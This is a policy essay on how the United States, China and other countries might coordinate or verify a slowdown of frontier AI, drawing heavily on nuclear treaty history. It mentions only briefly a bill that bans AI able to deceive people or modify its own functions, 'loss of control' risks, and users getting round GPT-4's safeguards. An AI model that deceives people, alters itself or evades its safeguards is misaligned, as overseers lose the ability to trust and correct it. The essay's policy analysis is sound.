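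The AI Futures Project assumes a secret project could be much larger than the table suggests, because the deal it envisions comes near the end of the decade, when the world should have far more chips. Its middle estimate for a secret Chinese project is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of discovery. That many chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in two days. Even so, the AI Futures Project thinks a secret intelligence explosion would take more than a decade.

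Their main reason is that an intelligence explosion would take more than one large training run. Researchers, human or AI, have to try many ideas, and most trials need chips. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to compute raised to the power *k*. With 1.5% of the compute, a secret project would need about 8 years to do what all the compute could do in one year if *k* is 0.5, about 12 years if *k* is 0.6, and 67 years if *k* is 1. Nobody knows the right value, and a project that needed only a few good ideas would be much faster. The secret project would also get no new chips, while the legal data centers kept growing.

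Better algorithms are the main threat to this estimate. If they halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after about six years 1.5% of the chips could do what all of them can do now. Plan A therefore aims to slow progress in algorithms while letting the number of legal chips grow, on the grounds that a secret project could copy algorithms but not chips. This aim is hard to reconcile with the plan's rule that companies publish their research, because the people running a secret project could read that research too.

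In a debate with the AI Futures Project, one critic said researchers would probably find a method for producing superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to stop them from sharing discoveries. The team replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant asked what would keep the two governments in the deal if only they knew such a method, since each could use it without the other noticing. The critic answered only that keeping it from everyone else would gain some time. Neither design deals well with this problem once a dangerous model can run on a few hidden chips.

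A contributor who worked on Plan A prefers to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and guesses that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also leave less to fuel a renewed race. But hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total, and any secret project would benefit from every improvement in algorithms.

The prospects for catching or outpacing a secret project also depend on when the deal begins. The authors are fairly confident if it begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and more worried if it begins after AI has taken over much of the research. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If the monitoring equipment takes up to two years to build, engineers would have to start on it before the two governments had agreed to use it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington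 recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

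## What to do if China or the United States does not sign

Most countries could stay outside an AI agreement for some time without ruining it, but China and the United States could not. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

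American restraint would delay the world's most capable models even if China refused to sign, for as long as the American lead lasted. If the United States refused, Chinese restraint would only make an accident at a Chinese laboratory less likely. It would not delay the most capable models, because the Americans are already ahead.

The United States has so far refused more explicitly than China. China's foreign ministry attacked Amodei's proposal without saying what China would do if the United States slowed down. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He added that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

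### Slowing down alone

The United States could slow down on its own and use the time its lead gives it for safety work. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 gives some idea of what that time could achieve. The company spent about six months making the model safer before releasing it in March 2023, and in its own tests GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests. Users soon found ways around the safeguards.

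Six months would be enough to test and repair existing models, protect them better against theft and let outside evaluators look for problems. Building the monitoring equipment for a treaty would take longer, possibly up to two years, and Scher and colleagues think that making superintelligence safe could take decades.

American companies might make better use of their months of lead if they waited until their models were almost dangerous, then used the whole lead to slow down. Amodei saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to learn much from, and the same reasoning supports waiting. But companies would have to recognize when their models were almost dangerous, and their lead might have shrunk by then.

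Restraint by one country can also lead a rival to follow, though the Cold War record is mixed. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty or inspections.

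The difference was probably that by 1991 both governments were afraid of losing track of nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart, whereas in 1985 the Americans still wanted to test new designs. A unilateral slowdown would likewise work best if China already wanted to slow down and only doubted American intentions.

If the United States stopped developing AI and China did not respond, the United States would have no lead, no agreement and less to bargain with. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) is skeptical of most talk of an AI race but agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues. A partial slowdown would be less risky, because Chinese developers who depend on copying American models might take years to catch up with an America working at half speed, if they ever did.

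### Starting with the democracies

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks, so that others could check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei does not insist on this order, and Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

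An essay Amodei published in June suggests what the common standards might contain. As *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes it, governments would require independent tests of models above a certain amount of compute. They could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, or that could automate research that made those dangers worse.

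Beginning with democracies makes sense because they could agree sooner and could offer China a working system instead of a draft. But nearly all the frontier developers in democratic countries are American, so the second step is mostly an agreement among American companies. Amodei acknowledges that some of it would be legally difficult. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies would need the government's help. This plan therefore works much better if China refuses to sign than if the United States does.

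The Missile Technology Control Regime followed a similar sequence. Seven democracies set it up in 1987 to limit exports of missiles and their parts. China stayed outside, but in 1992, after the United States agreed to lift sanctions on two Chinese companies, it promised to follow the rules. When China applied to join in 2004, the members turned it down because they didn't trust its export controls. A group of democracies can therefore influence China without making it a member, though China had not helped write these rules and its compliance remained in dispute.

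A bloc formed without China would also confirm Beijing's suspicion that the aim is to contain China. State media already compare Amodei's plan to Pax Silica, and Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. In November Amodei restated the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This wording is friendlier than talk of authoritarian governments, but it keeps the condition Chinese critics dislike most.

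American critics make the opposite complaint. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. Both complaints could be justified before China joined, when American companies would be holding back and China would still feel threatened. The democracies could make China feel less threatened by publishing the terms on which it could join and saying which chip restrictions they would lift if it did.

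### Promises that depend on each other

A government that fears slowing down alone could promise to slow down only if its rival does too. Suppose the United States passes a law that takes effect once China has passed the same law. With the earlier payoffs, the United States gets 4 if China passes the law and 2 if China does not, because both countries then keep racing. Without the law, the United States gets 2 whatever China does. Passing the law therefore cannot lower the United States' payoff and might raise it by 2 points, even in the prisoner's dilemma.

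Amodei made a personal promise of this kind in December, when he said he would support a verifiable freeze that included China. But the arrangement only helps the two countries get started. Once both laws were in force, either country could gain by cheating in secret, so they would still need inspections.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows how conditional promises can stall. The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named countries have ratified it. All 44 had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the negotiations, so the list included every country thought able to build a bomb. This meant that the treaty would not bind any of them before it bound their rivals.

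The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature, although nearly 180 countries have ratified it. The United States and China both signed on the first day. In 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification, which required a two-thirds majority. China has never ratified the treaty, and many analysts think it is waiting for the United States. India objected to being on the list of countries that must ratify before the treaty can take effect, refused to sign, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position.

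The list's length was part of the problem. If each of 44 countries independently had a 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would is only about 41%. An AI agreement could start with just two countries, but they would be the most reluctant ones. If each independently had a 70% chance of ratifying, the chance that both would is still only 49%.

The nuclear test ban has achieved a good deal without taking effect. Its monitoring network was built anyway and detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, and for at least 25 years after 1998 no other country openly tested a weapon. The nuclear powers could wait because they had already tested their main designs, but AI companies would have a reason to train as much as possible before a limit took effect. To prevent this, both governments could freeze the largest training runs on the day they signed, for perhaps six months, and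 let the freeze lapse if either failed to ratify.

### A ban at home

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want the United States to ban superintelligence without waiting for China. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy it. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that beats humans in most kinds of mental work, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

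The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach that total in about 29 days. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", as Sanders and Casar call it in their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

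A Chinese company that wanted to sell advanced AI in the United States would presumably need a charter too. The bill would have much less power over what that company does in China. Under the bill, American policy would be to prevent superintelligence anywhere through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. A charter system would also have trouble with Chinese open-weight models, which Americans can download without buying anything.

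An earlier Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would put more direct pressure on other governments. The bill, introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws to protect people from AI's dangers, so a foreign government could gain access to chips by regulating AI.

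The best reason to legislate first is that the United States could not carry out an agreement without new legal powers. A law would also bind every American company at once, so none would lose customers to a less careful American competitor. It would be much harder to reverse than a chief executive's promise. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the September bill.

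Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The objection is stronger because the pause could be long. Nothing China did would end it, and new agencies are slow to start. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If the AI department took that long, the pause would last two and a half years, five times the six months that Scher and colleagues think a unilateral American pause would gain.

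The bill might also ban too much. It bars systems from having "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has such traits. In a statement (ITIF, 2026), Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical and scientific progress.

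In September, the bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill. Reason reported that Casar has since described a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the new Congress. This ban would be easier to reconcile with competition from China because companies could keep improving their models by other means, though they would give up what may be the fastest method.

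### Keeping the lead and waiting

A more cautious government could keep its companies ahead for now while preparing to slow down later. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have called this kind of strategy "freedom of action". IFP makes a related case for "option value", arguing that the United States should invest now so that it has a choice later. It wants the United States to prepare to verify an agreement with China, and it wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification technology and guidelines for automated AI research.

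The preparation would cost little compared with what is at stake. Suppose it cost $10 billion, near the top of Kokotajlo's estimate for the first monitoring hardware, and had a 10% chance of being used. It would still be worth paying for if having it ready when a deal became possible were worth more than $100 billion.

It is less clear that a bigger lead would help. Anthropic argues that engagement with China on safety is more likely to succeed if the United States tightens its chip controls and defends its advantage than if China catches up. The earlier calculation only partly supports this. When the United States had an 80% chance of winning, a deal suited both countries if China got about 18% to 27% of the benefits. If the American chance rose to 95%, the range would fall to about 5% to 13%. China would settle for less, but the range of shares that suited both countries would be about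 as narrow.

A clear lead could still help if it made the two governments agree on who was winning, since a deal is impossible when both are too optimistic about winning. But to stay ahead, the United States would have to keep developing AI quickly, which uses up the time it wants to preserve. The US government would also need to decide in advance which test result or accident would make it slow down. Otherwise, it can always find a reason to build one more model first.

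### If the United States refuses

The United States could stay out of a treaty or leave it in several ways. The president could decline to negotiate, as Trump has so far. A later president could sign a treaty and the Senate could reject it, as it did the comprehensive nuclear test ban. If the United States did join, a later president could withdraw. The country joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and began leaving again in 2025. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether the next president would keep an American commitment.

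Not everyone in Washington shares Trump's opposition. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards", and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban on superintelligence with Xi. Congress can pass laws on AI development and fund research on verification, but it cannot force a president to negotiate. Waiting for a different president could take too long, because Trump's term ends in January 2029, a few weeks after the date by which Kokotajlo thinks AI research is as likely as not to be fully automated.

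American companies could try to slow down without their government. A company that did so alone would be overtaken within months, and companies that did so together might break antitrust law unless officials approved their agreement. Outside evaluation is easier to arrange because it requires no agreement with competitors, but evaluators can only report that a company is moving too fast, not make it slow down.

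China would also have to decide whether to slow down without the United States. It could keep racing and blame the Americans. Slowing down would put it further behind, though it might make an American slowdown easier. Suppose the American lead is eight months and Chinese developers work at half speed for a year while the Americans continue as before. The lead would grow to fourteen months, and American companies could then delay nearly twice as long without losing it. Trump's remarks suggest that his administration would keep the larger lead rather than use it to slow down, so Chinese leaders would be taking a considerable risk by slowing down first.

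Beijing could more safely announce that it would accept limits if Washington did. It would gain goodwill in other countries and give up nothing while the Americans refused. The offer would therefore reveal little about Chinese intentions unless China also made a concession first, such as letting foreign inspectors into its data centers. Even without a concession, the offer would make an American refusal harder to defend, because Trump could no longer say that only the United States would be slowing down.

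### Middle powers without the two giants

Other countries could also start without either of them. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that like-minded democracies were cooperating on AI so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the largest technology companies.

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the most ambitious plan, a coalition that would restrict trade with any country that tried to build superintelligence, including the United States and China. Each new member would make exclusion from the coalition's trade more costly, until even those two countries had reason to join.

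A coalition of middle powers could do much more about a Chinese refusal to sign than an American one. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are home to companies that the makers of advanced AI chips cannot do without, which in theory gives the coalition considerable leverage. But the Netherlands restricted its exports of lithography machines to China under American pressure, and using the same leverage against the United States would be much harder. The Dutch manufacturer ASML gets the light sources for its extreme-ultraviolet machines from a subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off the supply. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defense.

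Countries that do sign can still set rules for their own markets. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers that offer a model in the EU must assess and reduce its serious risks if they trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission can order a model off the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue. American and Chinese companies have to comply or give up some 450 million potential users. But the law applies mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, so it would do little about a laboratory in California or Hangzhou that kept its best model for its own research.

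Some governments have sought agreements directly with AI companies. On 9 November, six countries, among them France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

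The Paris Call will not slow anyone down, but it shows that American companies will make promises to foreign governments without their own government joining. The alerts could be useful if they reach countries that the United States and China leave out of their bilateral channel. When other leaders called for restraint at the UN in September, Aguirre (2026) replied in *Statement*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, that such calls were welcome but the urgency required practical solutions.

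Middle powers could contribute most by developing ways to verify an agreement before China and the United States want one. They did this for nuclear testing. In 1976 Sweden persuaded the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of scientists to work out how countries could jointly detect underground explosions. The group ran its first worldwide trial in 1984, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still testing regularly, and its later trials became the basis of the test ban's monitoring network. Similar work on AI could begin at national AI institutes and data centers in the middle powers, where researchers would not need permission from Washington or Beijing.

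## Which other states could stay outside, and what could persuade them to join

If Washington and Beijing agreed on a slowdown, every other country would still be legally free to ignore it. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates obligations for an outside state only if that state expressly accepts them in writing. The two governments could tell their own companies what to build and whom to sell to, but India or the United Arab Emirates could train a model of any size without breaking the agreement.

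The United Nations Security Council is a partial exception, because UN members have promised in the charter to carry out its decisions. The Council relied on that promise in 2004 when it passed Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to have laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. China and the United States could propose a similar resolution on AI, but the two countries would still have to win over other governments, since it would need nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from Russia, Britain or France.

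Taiwan probably could not sign an agreement, because most governments do not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan considers itself bound by the principles of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without being a party, and lets in international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

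### Who could matter

Few of the other 190 or so countries could do anything that a slowdown would limit. Those few fall roughly into three groups, with some overlap: countries that make chips or chipmaking tools, countries with large data centers or strong AI companies, and countries that might take in firms leaving countries with stricter rules.

Other governments' control over the AI supply chain is easy to overestimate. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares 47 countries and territories, separating what a country's companies do from what happens on its soil. Swiss companies have nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies have one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Neither kind of connection is enough to give a government control. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters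 in London but an American owner.

The chipmaking countries have the most power over an agreement. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and it depends on Dutch machines, German optics, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory. None of these countries could make a modern AI chip alone, so one that refused to join would do harm mainly by selling to others. They could also lose a lot of business, since high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in about half of TSMC's revenue in 2024. The MIRI draft would ban large training runs and so probably reduce demand for chips. Plan A would let the number of legal chips keep growing, so these countries would presumably find it easier to accept.

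Data centers are more concentrated than chipmaking. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Stanford HAI put the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so those other countries have perhaps 3 million. A country with 1% of the world's total would have 171,000 and, at the 40% utilization assumed earlier, could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 17 days.

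But American companies own much of that hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Congress could regulate what those companies do with their chips abroad, and a host government would have to seize the chips to use them against the owners' wishes.

The other countries' share could grow quickly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* adds up the gigawatt-scale data centers that companies and governments have announced outside the United States, China and Europe:

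| Country | Announced capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 |
| India | 5 |
| South Korea | 4 |
| Canada | 3.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 |
| Brazil | 2.5 |

One gigawatt can power roughly 700,000 H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The UAE's 5 gigawatts could therefore run about 3.5 million, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China today. Developers often build less than they announce, and the forecast puts only about 11% of the world's compute outside the United States, China and Europe at the end of the decade. But any one of these six could have enough compute to matter.

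A country could also become a haven for companies trying to avoid the limits, and its main attraction would be speed. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive places to build AI data centers, largely because big projects move fastest there. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, and would cost an American data center more than a doubling of electricity prices would. If a slowdown held up construction in the United States for a year, developers would have a strong reason to look at those four countries.

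Chinese companies already use foreign data centers in this way. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington moved to tighten limits on advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand to close a loophole that Chinese firms were using. Chips also leak out of host countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling.

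AI researchers are easier to relocate than servers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, so a state outside the slowdown would gain a good deal by attracting a few hundred of them, though it would still need chips for them to work with.

### Could a third country catch up?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. If they are right, the founders would have only that long to bring in every capable country. This appears to conflict with Plan A. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that including other countries "isn't strictly necessary", because none of them can do much with AI, in which case rewards for joining would be mostly a courtesy.

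But they are describing different situations. Scher and colleagues' figure of a couple of years applies to a deal between the United States and China that nobody enforces in other countries. Alexander assumes the two countries have already taken joint control of the supply of new chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, agrees with Alexander that many of the problems outsiders pose disappear if they don't have the chips. It expects a country short of compute would need many years of research to overcome the members' advantage.

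How soon a country outside the agreement could catch up depends heavily on chips and research. Suppose the most capable such country has a twentieth of the compute it would need to match the frontier, and the frontier stands still. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third every year. If that continued and the country could use the improvements, it would match the frontier in roughly three years without adding any compute.

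| What the outsider can still get | Years to reach the frozen frontier |
|---|---|
| Compute that doubles yearly, and algorithms improving 3× a year | 1.7 |
| No new chips, and algorithms improving 3× a year | 2.7 |
| No new chips, and algorithms improving 1.5× a year | 7.4 |

The slower rate of 1.5 is a guess at the effect of American and Chinese laboratories stopping the relevant research. In this example, stopping new chips gains one year, and slowing research as well gains almost five more. Plan A's rule that companies publish their research would help outsiders as much as it would help secret projects. But the frontier would keep advancing under Plan A until the mid-2030s, so an outsider would have to catch up with improving systems during the first years. After that, the two countries would be held at a fixed ceiling while outsiders kept working.

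Some researchers think the outsiders could do better by working together. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that European and other "bridge powers" could pool enough compute to produce frontier models within a few years, but would probably need much more investment to keep up after that. It also finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left home long ago for jobs in California, and some of them might not want to return.

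Alexander also takes the cooperation of chipmaking countries for granted. He writes that the important companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman objects that Plan A treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are central. Taiwan might wonder what else the United States had conceded to get China to sign. The Netherlands and South Korea have usually gone along with American chip restrictions, after some argument, but those restrictions left them free to sell to most of the world.

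Kokotajlo is less dismissive than Alexander. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he wants the agreement to start with two countries but eventually include every country that controls a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain.

### What members could offer

Rewards matter because safety alone gives most countries little reason to join. If the United States and China slow down, Brazil is safer whether or not it signs, so it can free-ride on their restraint. It would gain from joining only if the benefits reserved for members outweighed the burden of complying.

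*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report by Dennis and Manning for the research organization GovAI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic and wider social benefits. It covers several motives for sharing, including development and helping poorer countries build their own technology. Another motive, which bears directly on a slowdown, is to get other countries to adopt common rules by making access to AI conditional on adopting them.

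Under the MIRI draft, members could keep using existing models, and only members could own or run large groups of AI chips. Members could use the coalition's supervised computers for socially beneficial purposes, and the coalition could approve exceptions to its training limits for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and help with costs. The members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would fund the entire regular budget, so other members would pay no dues.

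But they would give up some independence. A Brazilian university that wanted to use more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both physically present. Each member would also have 120 days to find its large groups of chips and move them to declared sites.

Plan A is more generous, offering countries that follow the rules data centers on their territory, access to the approved AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems produce. Each country would still regulate its own companies. Hosting data centers might be less attractive than it sounds, because the owners would be ready to destroy the chips if the deal collapsed.

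A share of AI income would appeal most to large, poor countries. If the American and Chinese AI industries earned $1 trillion a year and gave 5% of it to the 6.4 billion people who live elsewhere, each person would get about $8 a year. India would receive more than $11 billion, while the UAE, with about 11 million people, would get less than $90 million. That would be too little to influence what the UAE did with its planned AI campus, which could cost over $200 billion at roughly $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including the chips. To attract the countries most able to develop AI, the founders would have to pay each country according to what it gives up, and poorer countries would probably call that unfair.

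Neither design gives other countries much say. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China must agree on every new policy, and either can veto the technical staff's decisions. The two can invite other members to join their discussions and see sensitive information, but those members can't vote unless they are added to the council. Alexander describes the other countries in Plan A as observers that sort of vote but not really. The essay *AI 2040* criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for making decisions, so a larger say in it might not be worth much anyway.

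The founders have a reason to keep the number of vetoes small, since each additional one makes it harder to respond to a new danger. The IAEA's board is a compromise that an AI agreement could copy. It has 35 members, 13 chosen mainly for their advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected by the full membership, and it takes most decisions by majority vote. Many countries get a turn on the board, and no single country can block an ordinary decision. Washington and Beijing could insist on a veto over the main limits but let a wider board decide on exceptions, inspection schedules and access to the shared computers.

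A promise of protection might persuade some countries more than any of this. It was probably the most valuable reward in the nuclear case. Scher and colleagues mention security as a possible benefit of membership but do not develop the idea.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, members get a right to civil nuclear technology and a promise of help with it, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

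The treaty now has 191 parties. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but even today there are only nine.

It is hard to say how much the offer of civil technology contributed to this. Many members never had a serious chance of building a bomb. West Germany, Japan and South Korea did, but American promises of protection gave them less need for one. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret weapons work. The bargain probably mattered most to undecided countries, because it let them say they had gained something for giving up the bomb.

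India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India said the treaty unfairly allowed some countries to have nuclear weapons and not others. Its more pressing reason was China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. Pakistan would not join while India stayed out. Israel was surrounded by hostile states. It has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though nearly all experts believe it does. The civil nuclear technology that the treaty offered could not outweigh the threat each country thought it faced.

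North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors in return. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and the next year it threatened to leave. The United States then offered it two reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year to stay in the treaty and freeze its nuclear program. That deal collapsed in 2002, before the reactors were finished. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

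The NPT requires only three months' notice to withdraw, and a country can leave with the equipment and knowledge it acquired as a member. MIRI's draft agreement tries to prevent this by requiring a departing country to spend a year helping to neutralize its large groups of chips and anything else that could help it build superintelligence. This would work well if the country cooperated, but one that wanted to race could expel the inspectors.

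India's later history is more troubling for anyone designing rewards. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and gradually cut India off from foreign nuclear technology. By 2008 Indian power stations were running at only about half capacity because they were short of uranium. That September, after a US campaign, the group exempted India from its rule against nuclear sales to countries that keep some nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection, including some still under construction, and to continue its pause in testing, but it kept its weapons and did not sign the NPT.

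India waited 34 years, then received most of the benefits of membership without making the concessions that members had made. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and the United States refused, but China built it more reactors anyway. Other governments could conclude that a large country can benefit from refusing to join if a great power wants its friendship, as the United States wanted India's help in balancing China. A small country without a powerful friend would learn that it would not benefit from refusing.

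Defenders of the exemption argued that India was never going to disarm, so it was better to have inspectors in 14 reactors than to keep punishing it. The same argument would come up over AI. If a large country refused to join but offered to open most of its data centers to inspectors, the members would have to choose between learning more about what it was doing and keeping membership valuable.

India could itself be that country. It has plans for 5 gigawatts of data centers, and it has stayed out of both the NPT and the nuclear test ban, partly because of their unequal terms. An AI agreement that gave vetoes to the United States and to China, India's main rival, but not to India would repeat the arrangement that India has rejected since 1968.

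An AI agreement might also have to succeed more completely than the NPT. The world has lived with four nuclear powers that either refused to join the treaty or left it, because a country can own a bomb for decades without using it. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange. If they are right, members would need ways to stop the remaining states from building one, even if nearly every state joined.

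### Rewards that spread the technology

The nuclear case also shows that a reward meant to discourage a state from developing a capability can instead provide it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

It is less clear how often this happens. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that had received civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they felt threatened. In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programs had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. He thought this was partly because a nuclear power program attracts attention and gives other countries something to withhold. If he is right, members can fairly safely offer a reward that they can take back.

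| Reward | Could members take it back? | Could it help build a forbidden model? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income | Yes, by stopping payments | Little, if members control chip sales |
| Remote use of approved models | Yes, at once | Somewhat, through distillation |
| Data center on the country's soil | Only by disabling or seizing the chips | Yes, a great deal |
| Published training methods | No | Yes, if the country has chips |

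Giving a new member a data center would be particularly risky. If the data center had 100,000 H100-equivalents and the member's government threw out the inspectors, it could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in about seven hours. Members could reduce the risk by fitting the chips with locks that need a new code every few days, or by limiting the connections between groups of chips, as inspectors might do anyway. But no lock has yet proved secure against a determined government that has the hardware.

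The founders could avoid most of this by keeping the chips at home and letting other countries use them remotely, but many governments don't want to depend on others in that way. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* urges middle powers to pool the resources that need scale while keeping control over how they use AI, and to build independent capacity where they need it. Recent American restrictions in Southeast Asia give these governments a reason for caution, since four countries may lose access to chips partly because of what Chinese customers did with the chips there.

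The founders could make remote access more dependable by promising a minimum amount for, say, ten years and letting a neutral panel decide whether a member had broken the rules badly enough to lose it. This would give the founders less control over the reward, but a government that feared losing access over an unrelated dispute would have more reason to join.

### Rewards for waiting

A country may also refuse at first because it hopes for a better offer. Suppose membership is worth 10 points a year and the country is planning ten years ahead. If it joins at once, it gets 100 points. If it waits a year and then gets terms worth 12 points a year, it gets 108. Waiting a year is worthwhile if the terms improve by more than about 11%. Over a three-year period, they would have to improve by more than 50%, so countries that expect AI to transform the world soon have less reason to wait. But the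 members would also be more desperate in that case, and might well offer an improvement that large.

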